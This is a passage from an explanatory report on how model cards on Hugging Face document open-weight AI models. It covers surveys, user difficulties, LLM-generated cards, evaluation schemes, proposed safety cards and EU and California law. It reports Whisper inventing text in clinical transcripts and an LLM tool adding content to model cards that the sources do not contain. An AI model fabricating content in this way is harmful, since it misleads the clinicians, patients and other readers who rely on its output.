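The survey also found that publishers put some facts in different places from where reusers look for them. Test results go in the README file for 65.0% of publishers, while 37.7% of reusers expect them in the model card. On Hugging Face these are the same file, so part of the difference is in naming. The difference is more substantive for training settings, which publishers mostly describe in the README and reusers look for in configuration files.

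Most reusers check a model's origins only lightly. To verify a base model, 40.0% rely on labels and model cards, 34.7% on academic papers and 24.2% on the organisation's reputation. Only 14.7% inspect the weights or do a manual audit.

All these people write software. A developer can read the discussions on GitHub, measure how much memory a model needs, or run it on a test set. A clinician could try a summariser on a few letters, but she is unlikely to find details the card omits by reading a research paper's code. She can still choose a different model if she notices an omission, but she won't notice that the training data section is absent if she doesn't know a card should have one.

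### How much trouble does poor documentation cause?

In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied problems people reported while using software built on other people's models. They read 8,373 reports from 31 open source GitHub projects, in data collected up to July 2023, and found 840 that concerned a model. They sorted the 915 separate difficulties in these reports into seven groups.

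| Difficulty | Number |
|---|---|
| Using the model, such as getting data in and out | 178 |
| Poor output, slow running and further training | 172 |
| Conflicts with other software | 118 |
| Information and documentation | 115 |
| Memory and hardware | 115 |
| Missing or faulty model files and settings | 111 |
| Requests for new features | 106 |

Documentation accounts for about one difficulty in eight, the same share as hardware, but few of these 115 difficulties seem to be about model cards. In 61, someone was asking how to do something, such as run the program with their own model. Another 26 concerned missing, outdated or wrong instructions, 18 were requests for other material such as training scripts, and 10 concerned tutorials and demonstrations. Many were complaints about the programs' guides, and a better model card on Hugging Face would not fix those.

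The count could also understate the problem. Someone who gives a model the wrong kind of input because its card doesn't specify the right one will probably report an error, which would be counted under "using the model". Readers of the reports can seldom trace a failure to an omission in the card.

A later study, *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers remain unsure how the models they already use behave. It followed 323 projects through 4,988 releases. Developers changed the models in their software about a third as often as they changed ordinary code libraries, and tended to add new models without removing old ones. One reason they recorded, testing a model already in use, has no counterpart for libraries. In one project, developers added a multilingual version of BERT to check how the software split up text in newly supported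 languages.

If developers rarely replace a model, its card matters most when they choose it. New visitors will see a limitation that the uploader adds to the card a year later, but people whose software already contains the model may never see it.

### Does poor documentation lead to harm?

The evidence on this question is mostly limited to downloads and what people say they would do. None of these studies traces a gap in a model card to a bad decision and then to an injured patient or a rejected job applicant. Rao and colleagues came closest to testing choices directly, in a trial that asked people to choose between two models, but the choice was an exercise and nobody used the chosen model afterwards.

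Individual cases can illustrate a missing fact or an unheeded warning, but they can't show how often either matters. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* describes a model trained on images and captions from LAION, a large public collection. According to the paper, a 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in one of the LAION datasets. The model had more than 1.04 million downloads from Hugging Face in September 2024. Its card warned that the data was "uncurated" but did not mention the abuse material or link to the study. Some people would surely have picked another model if they had known. The download figure can't show how many, and a good part of it probably came from automated systems that would have kept fetching the file anyway.

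The breast cancer tool INFLUENCE is a clearer case of use outside the tested population, because people wrongly used it to choose a first treatment. But clinicians encountered it as a medical tool, not as a download with a model card. It is unknown whether a better warning would have prevented the misuse.

In the best-documented case, the developer did publish a warning. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that anyone can download, sometimes invents text that nobody spoke. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2024) reported that the invented text can include racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imagined medical treatments. OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", and its online disclosures also recommend against using it in "decision-making contexts", according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is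 flawed, researchers say*.

Hospitals used Whisper even though its developer had warned about its use in such settings. The investigation found that about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a transcription tool built on Whisper by a company called Nabla, according to IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error-prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024). This does not establish that a sentence invented by the tool injured a patient.

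More documentation might not have helped here, since the relevant warning was already public. Nabla and the hospitals that bought the tool could have acted on it, but a clinician who opens the software to dictate a note has no reason to look up the model inside it.

Nabla responded by monitoring the errors, and said it detects invented content from clinicians' comments and the corrections they make to their notes. That works only for errors a clinician notices. She may well catch a drug she never prescribed if she reads the note straight after the appointment, but she is less likely to if she signs off thirty notes at the end of the day.

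## Why are model cards often thin, and what would improve them?

OpenAI published a warning about Whisper, but most people who upload a model publish none. The best evidence on why comes from a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, in which publishers rated how often each of ten obstacles stopped them from documenting a model completely. The percentages are consistent with 39 answers, so one person would account for about 2.6 percentage points.

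| Barrier | Always or often | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Technical complexity of capturing every detail | 38.5% | 20.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 12.8% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| Documentation seems unnecessary for this model | 15.4% | 20.5% |
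| Dataset details are proprietary | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| Tools give too little support | 12.8% | 25.6% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Base model details are proprietary | 10.3% | 35.9% |

Secrecy matters less than one might expect, at least among people who answer surveys. But four of the five publishers who called competition a frequent barrier said it always stops them, so a small group probably withholds details on principle, and no template or tool will change their minds.

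The complaint about time is harder to interpret, because writing a card is quick only for someone who has already run the tests and kept notes. The cards that Liang and colleagues wrote for their experiment took about 40 minutes each, and 64% of the surveyed publishers release between one and five models a year, so most could write a year's cards in an afternoon if they had that information. But a developer who never tried a badger classifier on dark photographs can't describe how it handles them, however much time they set aside for the card, so faster writing would fix only part of the problem.

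Only 22% of publishers said that they document at least four fifths of their models completely, and they were judging by their own idea of "complete". Some information is also published where readers don't look for it. For 16 of 20 types of information, publishers and reusers differed significantly on where it belongs. For example, 56.1% of publishers put the model's name in the repository name, while 40.6% of reusers look for it in the model card. The count of 16 is probably too high, since some respondents used different names for the same file. Still, unlike a developer, who will search several places for a missing fact, a clinician will probably read only the first tab.

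### Prompts during development

One early remedy was to have developers write the card while they build the model. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, had read public model cards by hand and found that most teams used the term "model card" without documenting the model well enough for anyone to scrutinise it. The cards were especially weak on data collection, the meaning of test statistics and concrete measurement of ethical problems.

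DocML is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write notebooks. It lets them write, inspect and update a model card next to their code, and nudges them to fill in the sections they usually skip, especially ethics. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, the data scientists who had the tool managed their documentation better and thought more deliberately about ethics and the setting in which people would use the model.

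This is sensible, and it addresses the problem of forgotten details. But a laboratory session removes the main barrier, time pressure, and can't show whether people would keep using such a tool for months. DocML also wouldn't reach many of the people who upload the platform's many derived models. Someone who compresses another developer's model usually runs a ready-made script and has no notebook in which a prompt could appear.

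### Cards drafted by a language model

Bhat and colleagues left the writer in control instead of generating the text automatically, because they expected errors and biases. Language models have improved greatly since then. In August 2026, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested them on tidying existing cards and writing new ones.

The tidying program, MCTidy, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to reorganize model cards under a standard set of headings. The team tested it on 48 English cards from popular models, each at least 1,000 words long. They split each original card into separate facts, typically about 69, and one team member checked which facts appeared in the new version. Half of the new cards kept at least 93.8% of the facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. The lost facts included tips that a beginner would want, such as adding commas to make a speech model pause.

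The researchers also found that MCTidy had invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2%), most often under "primary intended users" and "ethical considerations" (15 cards each). It tended to list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" even when the original card named few or none of these groups. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat it added broad claims about safety practices that DeepSeek had not documented.

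The team considers these additions vague, easy to spot and low in risk, which may be true for an engineer, who skips such sections. But a non-specialist can read them more easily than anything else on the card, and a small firm that sees "businesses" among the intended users may take it as evidence that the model was designed for firms like it.

For the writing test, the team deleted the existing cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated research paper. The program, MCGenie, had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each section against the cited files, with GPT-5 settling disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections, 1.41 on average.

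That comes to about 31 faulty sections out of some 1,600, or 2%, which sounds much better than the same result expressed as 22 faulty cards out of 48. The per-card figure is more useful to a reader, since someone with a single card doesn't know which section to doubt. The verdicts should also be treated with caution, because no person checked them and one of the judges was the model that had written the cards. The judges also saw only the files that a card cited, so they could miss a contradiction in another file.

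About 60% of the errors were statements that didn't match the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Sometimes the sources conflicted. For example, the Whisper card listed 80 sound-frequency channels, following the paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128.

MCGenie could not state the licence on 25 of the 48 cards it generated, compared with 14 of the tidied originals. It left the training data blank on 17 cards (originally 3) and the caveats on 12 (originally 3). It was right to leave these gaps, because developers had often recorded the facts only in the deleted card. Of all the files, research papers made the most difference. Few small models have one, so the method works best for models that tend to have decent cards already.

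A draft model card would help publishers who are short of time, provided they check it, but a publisher in a hurry might approve it unread. A false section in a well-written card is harder for visitors to notice than an empty card.

### Compulsory templates

The reusers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed thought three changes were most likely to help: a compulsory card template, a requirement to declare base models and other dependencies, and standard naming rules. "HF already has a model card format, enforcing it is a small step," one wrote. The publishers preferred naming rules, strict version numbers and a diagram of each model's lineage, which would mostly make their own work easier. Ajibode and colleagues agree with the reusers and want platforms to make cards mandatory and automatically flag misplaced information.

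*The AI Model Risk Catalog* found that by 2024, most risk sections in model cards still contained only the request for details from Hugging Face's optional template. A check could reject those cards, but a developer who has tested nothing and can't leave the section empty will probably write "this model may contain biases". The card would then pass, and readers would learn nothing from the change. They might even know less than before, because the unfilled section at least showed that the developer had nothing to report. Two of the analysts who tried the interactive cards had a similar worry about adding safety guidance.

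The form could reduce this risk by accepting "not tested" as an answer, so that an honest developer doesn't need to invent a sentence. Questions with short, checkable answers, such as "How many examples did you test it on?", also leave less room for stock phrases than a heading like "Bias, Risks, and Limitations".

A platform could also limit the rule to popular models. Downloads are so concentrated that a rule for about 45,000 models would cover nearly all downloads. It would not help the badger ecologist, whose classifier might have had 60 downloads. For models like hers, a platform can probably require no more than a form of ten short questions before university groups and hobbyists stop uploading.

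### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's parts, an idea borrowed from ordinary software. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, a firm can search its lists for every product that contains that component. A hospital could check the list for its letter summariser to see whether a newly reported fault in a base model affects the tool.

Tracing a model's lineage by hand is currently hard. Only 31.4% of the reusers and 27.9% of the publishers surveyed had been able to trace a model further back than its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were information scattered over several sites and undocumented base models.

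The generator that Erfan and colleagues used does not solve this, because it works from the model's own page and cannot supply facts that the uploader left out. A more promising method is to record the facts during training. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool called AIBoMGen that logs the datasets and software as a model is trained and signs the result, so that anyone can detect later changes. It can help only with models whose developers use it from the start, which excludes the three million already on the platform.

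People who would have to produce the lists are not keen on them. Asked which changes would meet the most resistance, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of reusers chose compulsory use of SPDX 3.0, a standard format for such lists. No publisher named a tool for generating the lists as an improvement. One publisher compared tracking every data source to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". Some reusers doubted that the tools were accurate enough to be worth having.

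Clinicians will not open a file of this kind, so it would help them only if the platform turned it into a plain sentence on the model's page, such as "This model was made from Llama 3.1, and Meta's terms also apply." Hugging Face could already show such a sentence for any model whose uploader fills in the base model field.

### Test results from someone other than the author

Reusers worried most that a model would perform worse than its developer claims, and a better card from the same developer can't fully address that. Letting other people publish results for the model could help, but the results need to be comparable, and many currently are not. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's early LLaMA 65B model, which has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because the test was run with different software.

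Every Eval Ever is a shared format for test results and a public collection of them on Hugging Face. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition. *Introducing Evaluation Cards* explains that Hugging Face hosts the coalition with the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Each record shows whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the test. It also gives the settings, whether a high or a low score is better and, if available, the model's individual answers. Unknown settings stay blank instead of being filled in with a default. The collection keeps contradictory results, so it can include both LLaMA scores, each with its explanation.

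Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contributes to the same effort. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models that comes with ready-made tests anyone can repeat. Every Eval Ever can convert Inspect's output automatically. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes the two groups' work on results that others can reproduce.

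Some of this is already reaching model pages. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced a scheme in February that lets anyone propose a test result for a model and marks reproducible results with a "verified" badge. Non-specialists can easily notice the badge but can also easily misread it, because it means only that someone could run the same test again and get the same number. A result can carry the badge even if the score is poor or the test has nothing to do with patient letters.

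Independence is another concern, because Hugging Face controls the badges and NVIDIA, which has moved to buy Hugging Face, publishes its own models.

By May 2026, Every Eval Ever held results for 22,235 models, less than 1% of the number Hugging Face hosts. Most of the benefit will therefore go to users of well-known language models. For a little-used classifier, the user's own test is likely to be the only independent one. An automatic check confirms that each submission to Every Eval Ever has the right fields in the right format, but not that anyone ran the test.

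### One package of card, use policy and licence

Chae and colleagues think better cards alone are not enough, because a card can inform people but can't oblige them to do anything. They want a safety card, a standard use policy and a licence written for open-weight models, all referring to one another.

The safety card covers different information from the usual model card. After identifying the model and its intended uses, the developer describes the model's origins, including any other company's model whose output went into the training data, since the new model may have picked up that model's habits of refusing or complying. The developer then reports what happened when testers requested something harmful directly, rephrased the request, disguised it as fiction or built up to it over several messages. An example answer is "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative", along with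 the size and date of the test. The card also has spaces for known failures and for whatever nobody has evaluated. A closing notice states that the card describes one release only, and that anyone who alters the model must update or replace the card.

Chae and colleagues rewrite the Apache 2.0 licence to cover a model and its output instead of source code, and to make clear whether people may train other models on that output. They attach the use policy to the licence, which would close the gap that makes Alibaba's policy for Qwen so hard to enforce. They also replace the copyright notice with the model card. If people had to pass on the card as they now have to pass on notices, distributing the compressed DeepSeek copy that the booking firm found, with its 24-byte card, would break the licence.

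Chae and colleagues answer several likely objections, including one from the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), who argued that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, impose costs, crowd out more useful information and widen the gap between more and less educated readers. Chae and colleagues reply that this criticism concerns ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for capable, technical users. This reply may work for engineers, but it leaves out the readers most affected, such as clinicians and shop owners, for whom disclosures tend to fail.

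They also concede that developers have an incentive to make their own models look good, and suggest audits by outsiders and checks by the platform. In response to doubts that such licences can be enforced, they propose measures that need no court, such as awarding safety badges or delisting models that people repeatedly misuse. They expect clear rules to help researchers by removing legal uncertainty. This is plausible for rules as specific as those in the safety card, but less so for a ban as broad as one on "medical advice".

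The greatest practical difficulty with the safety card is its length. It has more than a hundred boxes to tick or fill in, and most publishers already say they lack the time for their current documentation. Chae and colleagues describe their template as strongly recommended rather than compulsory, and report no trial of it with developers or readers. The parts on origins, untested uses and altered copies would be worth adopting by themselves, because they are short and a developer can complete them without running new tests.

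### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on documenting models. Its rules for general-purpose models, meaning models such as Llama that can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 gives providers of these models four main duties:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request;
- give firms that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
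- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source releases are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people access, use, alter and share the model, and if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. They still have to meet the other two. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Chae and colleagues, developers can often meet the public-information condition by publishing a model card, so the law gives some of them a reason to write one.

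The exemption is hard to reconcile with licences that restrict use, because it requires that people may freely use the model. Meta's licence, for example, excludes the very largest companies unless Meta consents. The licence that Chae and colleagues propose, with its list of forbidden uses, could raise the same doubt. A developer might then have to choose between forbidding harmful uses and keeping the exemption.

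Little of this paperwork reaches lay users. The technical documentation is for regulators, and the information on abilities and limits is for firms that build products. The booking firm might be entitled to that information, but its hairdressers would not be. The European Commission's standard form for this documentation covers intended uses and limitations, which a clinician needs to know, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish the completed form. They have to publish only the summary of training content, which doesn't show whether the model can handle medical letters.

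The rules also don't apply to most of the models non-specialists might look for. A model that identifies badgers or sorts reviews does only one job, so it isn't a general-purpose model, and Article 53 doesn't require its maker to document it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks only if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Chae and colleagues expect most open-weight models to fall outside it.

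### A minimum card for non-specialists

For most models, then, a better card depends on what a busy publisher will agree to write. The ten-line card below describes an invented classifier for the badger ecologist. Each line responds to a problem that researchers have observed.

| Line | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in and what comes out | Give it a photograph from a wildlife camera. It answers "badger", "other animal" or "empty". | Eight of the 20 analysts interviewed by Crisan and colleagues could not say what a model did after reading its card. |
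| What you need to run it | A web browser for single photographs. For thousands, a laptop and some Python. | Toma and colleagues found that about a quarter of users' questions concerned how to run a model or the hardware it needs. |
| Where it comes from | We trained an existing image model further and name the exact version here. | In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 45.3% of reusers named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model. |
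| How often it was wrong | We tried 1,200 new photographs from two English woods. It missed 30 of 200 badgers, and saw a badger in 12 of the 1,000 photographs without one. | Clinicians told Mingels and colleagues that they wanted counts of missed cases and false alarms. |
| Who tested it | Only we did. | Kadasi and colleagues found that developers' scores were a poor guide to results on other people's text. |
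| What nobody has tested | Snow, cubs, and cameras outside Britain. | Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on broad warnings without saying how the developers had tested the model. |
| What not to use it for, and why | Do not count badgers with it, because one animal can appear in dozens of photographs. | Clinicians used the cancer tool INFLUENCE for a decision that its training data did not cover. |
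| How to check it yourself | Label 100 of your own photographs and compare. | Nine of the 11 conservation researchers surveyed by Young and colleagues would check output against their own data or local knowledge. |
| What the licence allows | Apache 2.0, for our work and for the base model. You may use it at work and sell your results. If you pass the model on, include the licence file. | Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models came without the licence text. |
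| Where to ask | Our email address, and the date when we last updated this card. | About 31% of the discussions with questions that Toma and colleagues collected never got a reply. |

Software could fill in some of the model card, such as the base model and the licence name, from the model's files. Only the maker can supply the lines about testing and misuse, which are also where a language model would be most likely to guess. A publisher who has tested nothing can still complete the card in about ten minutes by writing "nobody has tested this" where it applies, and an ecologist who reads that will know she has to do the testing herself.

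Nobody has tested the card on readers, so its wording may fail in ways the studies above don't predict. The badger example was also easy to write, because missing a badger harms nobody. For a model that summarises patient letters, the fourth line would need to give the number of dropped negations and invented drugs, and a clinician would have to read several hundred letters to count them.

Anyone who compresses or retrains the model could keep most of the original card and link to it. They would need to add a sentence to the line on errors: "These results are for the original model, and we have not repeated the test on this copy."
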